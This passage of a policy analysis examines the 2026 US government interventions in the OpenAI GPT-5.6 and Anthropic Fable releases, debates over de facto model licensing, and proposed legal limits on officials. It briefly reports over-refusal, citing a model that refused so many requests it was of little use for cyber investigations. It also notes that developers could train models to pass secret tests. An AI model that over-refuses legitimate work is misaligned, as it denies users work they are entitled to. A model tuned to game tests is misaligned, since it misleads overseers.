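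Secrecy also affects companies' behaviour. In August, a group of senators warned that American developers might overcorrect in response to a "black-box" process (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They feared that customers would then switch to Chinese models, and cited a model that refused so many requests that it was little use for investigating cyberattacks. A developer that has to guess the government's criteria, rather than design its safeguards to meet them, has reason to block too much.

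### Licensing in practice

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had in effect created a licensing system. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 delay that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

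The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It conceded that no single step created a licensing regime and that the controls on Anthropic might have been legitimate. But it argued that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. As one possible abuse, it described a White House naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, developed the argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026. There he asks which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

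"Licensing" describes the OpenAI case well. Officials asked the company to hold back a model that was ready, and the public got access only after those officials agreed. The term fits the Anthropic case less well, because Anthropic launched without permission and the government intervened three days later. Transformer called this the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts only after the fact. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would at least know how to apply and what it had to show.

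The two cases show that the government can control releases, and Kessler's answer suggests it intends to keep that option. But the cases involved only two companies and took place within four weeks, which is too little evidence to conclude that every new frontier model now needs approval.

### What the cases show about a reporting duty

Officials acted because they knew or believed that these models could help attackers, and to that extent the fear is justified. They were reacting to cyber capabilities, and the amount of compute played no part in either dispute. But the cases do not show that requiring reports leads to control, because OpenAI shared its information voluntarily and officials used export law against Anthropic.

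A government that received only compute notices could have treated Anthropic the same way. Fable was available to the public, so Amazon could test it, and Commerce could already issue is-informed letters.

Sharing mattered more in OpenAI's case. If officials had first learned what GPT-5.6 could do when it launched, they could not have asked for a limited preview, although they might have demanded a withdrawal later. Early information probably affected the timing of the government's action more than its ability to act. Acting early may also have done less harm. OpenAI delayed a broad launch by 13 days, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable when customers were already using it, and it stayed offline for more than two weeks. But the companies' relations with the administration differed so much that it is hard to know how much the timing mattered.

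Under the since-revoked 2023 order, BIS asked developers for test results in January 2024. The export law was already in force, but there is no known case of BIS using the answers to hold back a model. Models were much less capable then, so officials had less reason to try.

The 2024 design still carried a risk that its critics could have stressed more. BIS, which administers the export rules, would also have collected the red-team results. Its officials could have read about a dangerous ability in a company's quarterly answers and drafted an is-informed letter the same week. Having CAISI assess the risks separates that work a little from export control, but CAISI and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary.

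### Whether a law would have restrained officials

Several critics of the June controls want Congress to pass more AI laws. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government resorts to blunt tools because it has no standard way to evaluate models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic objected to the controls but said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. On this view, a legal duty to report test results would have restrained officials if the same law had specified what they could do with them.

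Such a law would require developers to report serious jailbreaks, let an agency order a repair by a set date, and allow a suspension only in the most severe cases. Suppose it had been in force in June and the agency had judged the jailbreak in Amazon's report to be narrow. The agency would have given Anthropic two weeks to build a better filter, about as long as it actually took, and Fable would have stayed online in the meantime.

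However, a law that restricted only the use of reported information might have made no difference. Amazon's findings were not in a report that Anthropic had to file, so the restriction would not have applied to them. Commerce would also have kept its export powers. Even where a restriction applies, officials who have read a confidential report know what to look for and can repeat the test themselves once the model is public.

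To restrain officials reliably, Congress would have to set limits on any decision to restrict a model, whatever information or power officials relied on. The Center for American Progress makes this point when it asks for mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override "regardless of the authority used". A law that covered only reports would have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic.

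### Limits that could keep a report from becoming a permission

The main limits would address weaknesses that the events of 2026 exposed.

| Limit | What the law would do | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Name the dangers that officials may ask about | The order named cyber capabilities; Commerce's letter cited a rule on military intelligence but identified no such use |
| Limits on use | List what officials may do with the results | The order called for terms on use and nondisclosure, but the framework is secret |
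| Published criteria | Tell developers in advance which findings can delay a release | The benchmark is classified, and Commerce's letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons |
| Judicial review | Let a court examine the evidence for a restriction | The order gave nobody enforceable rights; Commerce lifted its controls a week after a company sued |

If a law lets officials use reports only for research, they can't act when a report reveals a serious danger. A better law would let them act but require an additional step, such as confirming the result with an independent test. It could also give the reports to an agency that has no power over releases and let that agency refer a case only when a finding meets published criteria.

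Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft criteria for scoring jailbreaks. The criteria would be how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. If Sacks was right, it would score much higher on the first. With these criteria, the two sides would still have disagreed about the facts, but they would have known which facts mattered and could have tested the same claim.

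A government has good reason to keep some of its tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from the questions. It could still publish the level of danger that justifies delaying a release and who makes that decision.

Courts can help only if they have a decision to review. Anthropic received a letter that a judge could examine, but OpenAI received a request and complied. A law could require officials to write down any request to delay a release, give reasons for it, and disclose it within a set time. Temporary restrictions could lapse unless a court upheld them, as in one version of Anthropic's proposal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) adds that any licensing of weights should include American law's protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

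The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of these problems, but does not say which limits either bill contains. The Frontier Act is probably the House bill from July described earlier. Its national standards could give officials firmer evidence and make developers' results easier to compare, but they would not by themselves restrict what officials do with the results.
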